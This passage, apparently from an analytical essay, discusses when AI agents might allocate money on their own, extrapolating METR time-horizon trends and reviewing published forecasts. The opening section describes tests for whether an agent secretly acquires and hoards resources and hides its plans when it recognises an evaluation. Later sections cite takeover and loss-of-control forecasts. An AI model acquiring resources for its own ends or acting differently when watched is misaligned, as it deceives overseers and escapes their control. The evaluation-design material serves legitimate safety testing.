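The $300 charge fits more than one explanation, so an evaluator can't settle the question by examining that incident more closely. But the explanations predict different behavior when the circumstances change.

| Change to the test | Waste | Overreach | Independent goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task no longer needs the resource | Spending continues or stops for no clear reason | The agent stops taking it | The agent still takes it |
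| The agent gets a different task | No pattern | It takes whatever the new task needs | It takes much the same thing |
| Taking the resource harms the task | No clear response | The agent stops once the harm exceeds the help | The agent accepts a worse result |
| The task ends with some left over | The remainder lies idle | The remainder lies idle or goes back | The agent hides, saves or invests it |

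The third row is the most useful because it yields a number. The evaluator increases how much task performance the agent loses by acquiring the resource, and records the point at which the agent gives up. An agent that was only overreaching has no reason to continue once the loss exceeds what the resource adds to the task. If it does continue, it must be getting something else out of the resource. The same method can measure the agent's scruples if the evaluator makes the unauthorised resource more and more helpful until the agent takes it. This gives an estimate of Δ, the quantity on which Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem depends.

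These tests need a task with a clear end. An agent told to make "as much money as possible" may be following its instructions even if it hoards money forever, because no amount is enough. "Sell these forty mugs for at least $400" is a better test, because once the agent has sold them, it has no reason to get more money for the owner.

Giving the agent an easy way to ask for more money also helps. If it can request another $300 and usually gets it, but takes the money without asking, it has passed up an easier way to achieve its assigned goal. That doesn't prove the agent has a purpose of its own, since it may just be careless, but it rules out the explanation that it had no other way to do the task.

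The agent's written reasoning is useful but not decisive evidence. An explicit plan to save money for later use would be a strong sign, particularly if the agent then followed it. The absence of such a plan means less, because models don't write down everything that influences them, and an agent with a private purpose would have a reason not to mention it. Such an agent could also recognise a test and leave the money alone until it was over, so some of the opportunities in the tests have to look like ordinary work.

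An evaluator needs many runs to show that a system rarely acquires resources independently. If it never did so in 122 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, among 30,000 agents working at once, as on Anthropic's internal platform, about 700 would acquire resources independently.

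## Estimating a date from measured trends

To estimate when a more capable agent will arrive, forecasters usually take a measure of ability that has grown steadily and extend the trend to the level they care about. They most often use the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, the organisation that reviewed Anthropic's research, introduced this measure in March 2025. Calculating a date this way is easy, but it is harder to say what the date refers to.

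### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives its chance of success on a task of length *t*:

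P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with *h* = 4 hours and β = 1 would complete 50% of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a four-hour horizon means an agent completes about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, not, as is often assumed, that it can work alone for four hours. The agent typically finishes those tasks several times faster than the person would. The people METR times start with little knowledge of the project, so a four-hour task is one that takes a new hire four hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

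| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first five values come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks in January. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 is the one Anthropic gave in June.

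These numbers become much less certain towards the bottom of the table. For Opus 4.5, METR's 95% interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

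METR has since extended the set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Others have estimated recent horizons indirectly, from models' scores on other benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's critique of such forecasts, published the same month, cites one estimate in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours.

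### Turning the trend into a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant pace, the wait for any target is

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target / present).

Opus 4.6, the starting point for this estimate, had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4.

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
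|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 207 days | April 2028 | April 2030 |

All three paces have some support. The slowest is close to the seven months that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found for the period since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible speed-up to four months in 2024. The 89-day figure is METR's January 2026 estimate for models released since 2024. It predates the March correction, which would probably lengthen it by a few days.

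METR estimates that AI time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Progress may well have sped up, but the shorter periods also contain fewer models, so one or two unusually good ones can change the estimate.

The fastest row can already be roughly checked. By 20 November 2026, the horizon should have reached about 113 hours at 89 days per doubling, 62 hours at four months, or 31 hours at 207 days. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours fits only the slowest pace. His figure is presumably for a 50% success rate, since similar estimates that Naam cites are about nine hours at 80%. The check is weak because Todd inferred the horizon from an index of benchmark scores, and the 12-hour starting value may itself have been too high. Still, anyone quoting the fastest row's date of January 2027 should explain why Todd's indirect estimate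 is so far below that trend.

An error in the starting time horizon shifts the estimated date less than an error in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if horizons double every four months. Using a doubling time of 207 days instead of 89 delays the estimated date for a one-working-month horizon by 15 months and for a one-working-year horizon by 29 months.

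No one has tested whether METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals. If it did, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the doublings since 2024 fall in that easy stretch, because GPT-4o's horizon was only about six minutes. But the horizon still doubled about every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, which both lie beyond the easy stretch, so it doesn't fully explain the fast trend. There may be other easy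 or hard stretches between 16 hours and 2,000 hours, where METR has had few tasks or none.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do. The formula can still work if the line on METR's chart continues, whatever the line measures. But without equal steps, there is no deeper reason to expect the line to be straight.

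Progress could speed up or slow down. The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Progress could slow because companies have been putting a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that share can't grow indefinitely.

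Small changes in pace add up over 7.4 doublings. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the working year would arrive in November 2027 instead of July 2028. If each later one took 10% longer than the one before, it would arrive in mid-2029.

The 167-hour target is also partly a convention. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems don't depend on each other. A month of running the mug shop is partly like that. An agent that only reorders mugs and answers customers could manage with a horizon of an hour or two, as long as somebody or something kept restarting it. Borrowing in January to pay a supplier in March is different, because every purchase in between depends on it. A 167-hour horizon may therefore be longer than a simple shop needs but too short for a complicated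 company.

### Reliability and binding commitments

A 50% success rate is useful when failures are easy to undo. A programmer can run an agent's code, find that it doesn't work and delete it. A commitment of resources is harder to undo, so the agent needs a higher success rate before anyone benefits from letting it act.

Suppose the shop agent spends $240 on forty mugs. If it chose well, they sell at $10 each and the shop makes a $160 profit; otherwise nobody buys them and the shop loses the $240. At a 50% success rate, the shop loses an average of $40 per order. It breaks even at 60% and makes an average of $80 per order at 80%. Two bad orders at the start would use up nearly all of the owner's $500. The chance of that is 25% at a 50% success rate and 4% at 80%.

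The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from one success rate to another. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, however far it has got, so success falls with length the way a radioactive sample decays:

P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Setting this to 0.8 gives *t* = 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is shorter than the model predicts. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. Even the bottom of METR's interval for the 50% horizon, 110 minutes, would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes.

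A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon as then measured. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Under Ord's model with one failure rate for all tasks, six attempts at such a task would all succeed or all fail at most about 7% of the time. So an agent fails less because bad luck accumulates over hours than because it can't do particular things, some of which also occur in short tasks.

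If horizons double every four months, requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% moves the date for a one-working-month horizon from May 2027 to November 2027 under Ord's model. Using the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons that METR measured for Opus 4.5 moves it to about July 2028. Naam reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon off METR's chart as four hours, and starting from that figure gives a date around the end of 2027, so one model's ratio is not enough to determine the delay.

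Higher reliability will take longer to reach, but nobody has measured how much longer. Ord's model gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve, drawn through the two measured points, gives about seven seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, since the 80% horizon has. If so, requiring more reliability makes the estimated date later but doesn't change the growth rate. But for a commitment that could bankrupt a firm, the current horizon used in the formula is a guess, which makes the estimated date a guess as well.

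### From software to allocation

METR's original tasks are easy to score because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Deciding how to allocate money differs from these tasks in several ways.

Feedback in software is usually quick. An agent that breaks a program can run it, read the error and try again with little lost. In the simulated start-up that Chen and colleagues built, research spending takes days or weeks to improve the product, revenue follows billing cycles, and mistakes show up later as cancelled subscriptions and a damaged reputation. By the time an agent learns that a decision was bad, it may have made twenty more that depend on it. Slow feedback also makes it harder to train agents with reinforcement learning, which has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer.

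A manager also has less information than a programmer, who can read the whole program. The start-up's agent never sees how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay, and has to infer both from cancellations, support requests and social-media posts. Coding does help, since the strongest agents wrote programs that forecast cancellations and cash under different scenarios, but those forecasts could be no more accurate than the agents' guesses about the customers.

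Finally, the start-up's competitors react to what it does, unlike a bug that someone is trying to find. They quickly match general improvements to the product but take longer to match improvements aimed at one group of customers. An agent can therefore fund real improvements that no longer give it an advantage a few months later.

None of this necessarily slows the trend. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, but from very different starting levels. It considers much of that data less robust than its own. If horizons for allocation grow at the same pace but are a tenth as long, they reach a working month 3.3 doublings later. At four months per doubling, that moves the date from May 2027 to June 2028. If they are a hundredth as long, the date moves to mid-2029. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable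 tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so neither assumption is extreme.

Records of work inside AI companies give some idea of how far agents are from planning and committing resources without a human command. The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied a lot by type of work, with agents succeeding at monitoring training runs 79% of the time and at launching them 35% of the time. Launching a run commits computing power and monitoring one mostly doesn't, so the agents were much weaker at the task that resembles allocating resources.

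Naam uses this data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. After allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, he puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend.

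Part of that gap comes from whose time is measured. METR's tasks are timed by how long they take someone new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam's finding of slow growth also applies only to the 80% success rate. The length of task that agents completed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. In March they completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents seem to be getting better at completing harder work some of the time much faster than they are becoming reliable at easier work, and a sponsor handing over a budget needs reliability.

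A horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would have to double 9.3 times to reach a working month. If it doubles every four months, it will get there in November 2029, two and a half years later than METR's 50% horizon would at the same pace. If it doubles every 207 days, it will get there in early 2032. Both dates are too early if the slow growth that Naam found continues.

The business simulations also suggest a later date than the software trend does, but they can't be used to estimate one. Only three models in CEO-Bench ever finished with a profit. All three are newer than Opus 4.6, and none made a profit consistently across runs. Nobody has timed people on these simulations, and a simulated year might take a person a week or a month to play, so the results can't be placed on METR's scale. Profit is a poor substitute for human completion time, because the top models' earnings in the vending-machine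 test that Epoch AI tracks could double several times without showing that an agent could handle a loan.

A better measure would be the share of runs in which an agent stays solvent and ends with more than it started with, measured for successive models on the same simulator. This would take more runs than current tests use. An evaluator needs 14 successes in a row to claim, with 95% confidence, that an agent succeeds more than 80% of the time. With three runs per model, even a large improvement in reliability could go unnoticed.

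### Whether longer horizons bring better judgement

A sceptic can accept METR's measurements and still deny that they are strong evidence of how well agents allocate resources. On this view, agents have become better at working towards results they can check, and checking lets them recover from poor choices, but deciding what is worth doing is a different ability that could stay weak while time horizons grow.

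METR's November update contains some evidence for this. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more open-ended tests, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on them. Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work are further evidence, since no model met the standard for an employee.

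Long tasks do require some judgement, however. METR's example of a typical one is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that never abandoned a bad approach would run out of time. Weak results at one date are also poor evidence about the trend. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 planning tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, and within a few years another language model had outscored the dedicated planners. Companies can also train agents to make a profit, at least in simulators, because profit can eventually be measured, unlike the merit of a philosophical argument.

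This reply makes it plausible that judgement about money will improve, perhaps quickly. It doesn't show that judgement improves at the pace of METR's chart, and the sceptic is right that the chart doesn't show this either. METR's test of evaluation design is closer to what an allocating agent has to do, because the model has to come up with the options itself. METR would have to repeat that test on several generations of models before anyone could estimate a doubling time for judgement.

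## Weighing the published forecasts

METR's chart can't show when AI systems will have good judgement about money, so people who want a date usually take one from a published forecast. The well-known forecasts are about AI systems writing software, doing research, matching human experts, or surviving without people. None is about a system that commits resources without a command, so a reader has to work out which of the four cases each forecast applies to. It helps to ask who would be paying for the system if the forecast came true.

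### Running a business or a party

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, came closest to forecasting the shop. In 2023 he proposed a "modern Turing test" in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million (Fortune, 2023). The test falls under case 2 because someone else supplies the money and sets the goal.

Suleyman's timing hasn't held up well. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reports his prediction that within two years AI would create and sell products autonomously, with significant economic effects. By mid-2025 the best-known AI shopkeeper had been selling metal cubes at a loss, and the seven agents that tried to start businesses in 2026 found no real customers. Analytics India Magazine's *AI to Generate $1 Million On its Own in 3-5 Years*, written after Suleyman moved to Microsoft in 2024, points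 to 2027 at the earliest and gives the AI six months to make $1 million. Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he still called the test the next big milestone, but now required the agent to act legally.

Agents have already multiplied their money by ten in simulators. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged fourteen times its starting money in E-Commerce Bench, though it had a simulated year. A tenfold gain in six months takes growth of 47% a month. Even with real money, one success wouldn't prove much. An agent that put all $100,000 on a fair bet paying tenfold would pass one time in ten, and if twenty agents did this, there would be an 88% chance that at least one passed.

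Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a more modest prediction in January 2026 that is more useful here. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she was about 80% confident that by the end of the year an AI could organise a child's birthday party for around twenty guests within a budget, handling the invitations, food and decorations. She was about equally confident that it still couldn't organise a typical wedding for a hundred. Both tasks are case 2. The wedding is harder partly because its commitments depend on each other. For example, a deposit on the venue fixes the date before anyone has booked a caterer.

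### AI that does AI research

Most of the closely argued forecasts are about AI companies automating their own work. The best known come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose members wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The group's main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

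These dates depended heavily on METR's time horizons, which the group then considered the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when coding would be automated. By August it still found the method usable but saw serious weaknesses in it, one being that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

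waiting time = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. The date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, and that would move the arrival to spring 2030. With a present uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which is closer to what Anthropic's staff surveys imply, it would be November 2027.

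All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

Three months later the group changed its forecast sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

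People could still decide everything an automated coder builds and approve every expense. A superhuman researcher would have to choose experiments and assign processors to them, which is case 2 with a very broad mandate. In Cotra's version of this milestone, people set broad goals for thousands of agents, which then run dozens of experiments across hundreds of processors without further direction. In January she gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed.

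The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Even that would be case 2, because Anthropic or a rival would own the processors and could switch them off. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said more modestly that, if the trend in time horizons holds, AI systems could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. Such a system could carry out a longer mandate, but the forecast doesn't cover whether anyone would give it one.

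### General AI

Forecasts of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) are weak evidence about any particular case, because their tests don't involve spending money. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gave a date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The later milestone requires passing a two-hour conversation test, scoring highly on expert questions and showing some skill with robots, all of which a system could do without ever controlling a budget.

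The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its much stricter definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including finance chief and shop manager. This goes well beyond what case 2 needs. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

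In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that systems with his three properties would be possible and affordable by 2070. His twelve reviewers' estimates ranged from 10% to more than 99%, with a median of 70%. Their views on timing were a poor guide to their views on danger. Thorstad and Nate Soares gave similar estimates for 2070, 75% and 85%, but Thorstad put the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 0.00002%, while Soares put it above 77%.

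Carlsmith also came close to forecasting case 3 on an enormous scale. One of his premises is that deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying his probabilities up to that point gives about 14% by 2070. Two further steps, to permanent human disempowerment and to catastrophe, lower the probability to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised this estimate of the overall risk to more than 10%, but that doesn't show that he expected the systems sooner.

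### AI that could do without people

Cotra has also proposed a milestone, a "self-sufficient" AI population, that sounds like case 4. In Planned Obsolescence she defines it as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power plants and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with him and Cotra, he puts the chance that AI will no longer need humans within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. He doubts that robot hands are good enough, or that robots will soon be as cheap to maintain as a human body that works for decades. He also thinks that much of what chip-factory staff know has never been written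 down. Cotra replies that the robots' main weakness is cognitive, and that AI could learn the unwritten knowledge through training or trial and error.

Almost none of this matters for case 4, because a self-funding mug shop can pay a courier, rent a server and buy electricity from the grid. It needs people but no sponsor, so it could open next spring even if Lee is right about the fifty years. Lee and Cotra also discuss a weaker milestone, in which AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do the physical work. Lee thinks this could come a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, though he expects it to take tens of millions of people, while Cotra suggests thousands.

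Cotra's forecast of "unrecoverable loss of control" is the closest to an extreme version of case 4. The term means a population of AI systems that no human or organisation controls and that even the US military couldn't destroy or recapture. She gave this a 0.5% chance of happening by the end of 2026.

| Who | Event | Date or probability | Conditions | Made | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | AI creates and sells products by itself | Within two years | None reported | 2023 | Case 2 |
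| Cotra | Organises a child's party within a budget | About 80% by end of 2026 | AI costs no more than hiring a person | January 2026 | Case 2 |
| Cotra | Organises a typical wedding for 100 | About 20% by end of 2026 | Same | January 2026 | Case 2 |
| Cotra | Near-full automation of AI research | 10% by end of 2026 | At the leading company | January 2026 | Case 2, computing power |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Unclear at the time | April 2026 | Cases 1 and 2 |
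| Clark | AI builds its successor alone | About 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | None reported | May 2026 | Case 2, computing power |
| Anthropic | Tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | The trend holds | June 2026 | Capability for case 2 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Case 2, computing power |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | None | July 2026 | No case directly |
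| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, by agreement of the panel | Median 2050 | It arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | More than case 2 needs |
| Carlsmith | Systems with his three properties | 65% by 2070 | Possible and affordable, not necessarily built | 2021 | Large-scale cases 3 and 4 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within ten years | Automation of the physical industries too | January 2026 | Far beyond case 4 |
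| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median fifty years | None | 2026 | Far beyond case 4 |
| Cotra | Unrecoverable loss of control | 0.5% by end of 2026 | None | January 2026 | Extreme case 4 |

There is no comparable forecast for an agent that merely pays its own bills. Qu and colleagues call such an agent a near-term possibility but don't give a date.

### Whether progress in coding carries over

Five of the rows are about software or AI research, so they help estimate when an agent could run a shop only if agents that get better at coding also get better at business. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in Planned Obsolescence in March 2026, gives one reason to think they might. Five people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a month-long project can be divided into parts, and a year-long one nearly always can. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, manager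 agents might assign the parts to worker agents and keep a project of any size going.

She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so that no worker needs the overall picture might itself take two months. A manager agent that decides which workers get which jobs, and how much computing power each may use, is also making an allocation plan, so the argument assumes some of the skill in question. In the tests of dividing a budget, models were worse at allocating resources than at solving the problems themselves.

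There is some evidence on the other side. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. But those tasks had checkable answers, and METR's researchers found none of the models' open-ended evaluation designs useful. Running a shop falls somewhere between these two kinds of task, because its results can be checked, but only after the money has been spent.

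### Reliability or access

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks reliability is the bottleneck. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra published in Asterisk, he said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would solve it. But he said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it were slow and expensive. Cotra's wedding-planning example is therefore a good test, since both of them have in effect agreed to take it seriously.

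Other evidence suggests that access is a constraint. Even a perfectly reliable agent has no legal identity with which to open a bank account, and it still has to find customers. Lee misjudged a similar case six years ago, when he saw sidewalk delivery robots that seemed to work well and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, which he attributes to repairs, human labour and thin margins.

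Cotra doubts that regulation and habit will delay automation inside the AI industry for more than a couple of years once the capability exists. That seems reasonable for a company giving processors to its own agents, but it doesn't apply to an agent that Citi won't let log in. If reliability is the main obstacle, fixing it would lead quickly to case 2 and remove some of the barriers to case 4. If access is the main obstacle, case 2 could be routine for years before the first lasting instance of case 4. The second pattern looks more likely, at least for honest agents.

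### Whether AI research speeds itself up

The November revisions rest largely on METR's review of Anthropic. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guesses that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

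METR's range is wide enough to change the forecasts. Progress that would take 24 months at the old pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times the speed, 12 at twice the speed, and 8 at three times. Simply halving the time in an older forecast would also be wrong, because most of these forecasts already assumed that AI would speed up research somewhat.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz broadly accepts METR's finding but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people acted to slow things down. According to the same post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further than the AI Futures Project, warning of a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months and calling for a pause. In *AI R&D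 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the argument that matters most for the next year.

Faster research would presumably produce better AI shop managers too. But it wouldn't make customers decide faster or shorten a twelve-month trial, so evidence that an agent can keep a business going will lag behind the models by about the length of the trial.

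### What the doubters argue

The most direct evidence against the fast forecasts comes from Naam, who reports that agents at OpenAI and Google manage far shorter tasks at work than on benchmarks. He attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are selected. A program must be able to mark them as passed or failed, and such tasks are tidier than most real work. The AI Futures Project had already conceded part of this in August, when it gave uplift more weight than time horizons. But its uplift figures rely on surveys of employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

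Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published records as detailed as OpenAI's. The November forecasts are based on a review of Anthropic. The two sides are therefore mostly looking at different companies, and both could be right about the companies they studied. Task records from Anthropic in OpenAI's format would do more to resolve their disagreement than another benchmark.

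The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models lack a dependable model of the world and fail on unfamiliar problems. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. The 120 eggs that an agent ordered for a café with no stove fit his argument well. However, specific failures of this kind have often disappeared within a model generation or two, as the planning tests showed. Whether he is right about AGI also matters less than it seems, because an agent with poor understanding will manage badly but can still commit money, as this one did.

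Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI is about a decade away, partly because agents don't learn on the job the way an employee does. Results from the simulated shops support his point, since most agents there got no better at buying the same item again. One reply is that companies can retrain the models and improve the models' notes, which might be enough for a shop. Cotra agrees that agents lag behind people at learning on the job and at long-term memory, but still expects self-sufficient AI within about ten years. That is a stronger milestone than Karpathy's on a similar schedule, although people usually count Karpathy as a sceptic and Cotra as a believer.

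### Which forecasts were too slow and which too fast

Cotra herself has made errors in both directions. Her 2020 forecast, Bio Anchors, compared the computing power available for AI with estimates of what brain-like abilities would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that newer calculations moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, and that even 2043 now seems late. One cause was that she had underestimated the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

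In a forecasting survey for 2025, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated the leading AI companies' annualised revenue, predicting $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. She suspects the survey's starting figure was too low, which would make her error smaller. She still came third out of more than 400 participants, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*.

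Her forecasts for 2026 show the risk of overcorrecting. In January, her median for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she thought her January forecast was far too low and guessed over 100. Todd's November estimate of 30 to 40 hours is indirect, but it fits her January forecast better than her March guess.

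*AI 2027* has so far predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but they also published the misses, including a prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo reviews a much older set of his predictions. He had anticipated something like today's harnesses, but had also predicted events for 2024 that never happened.

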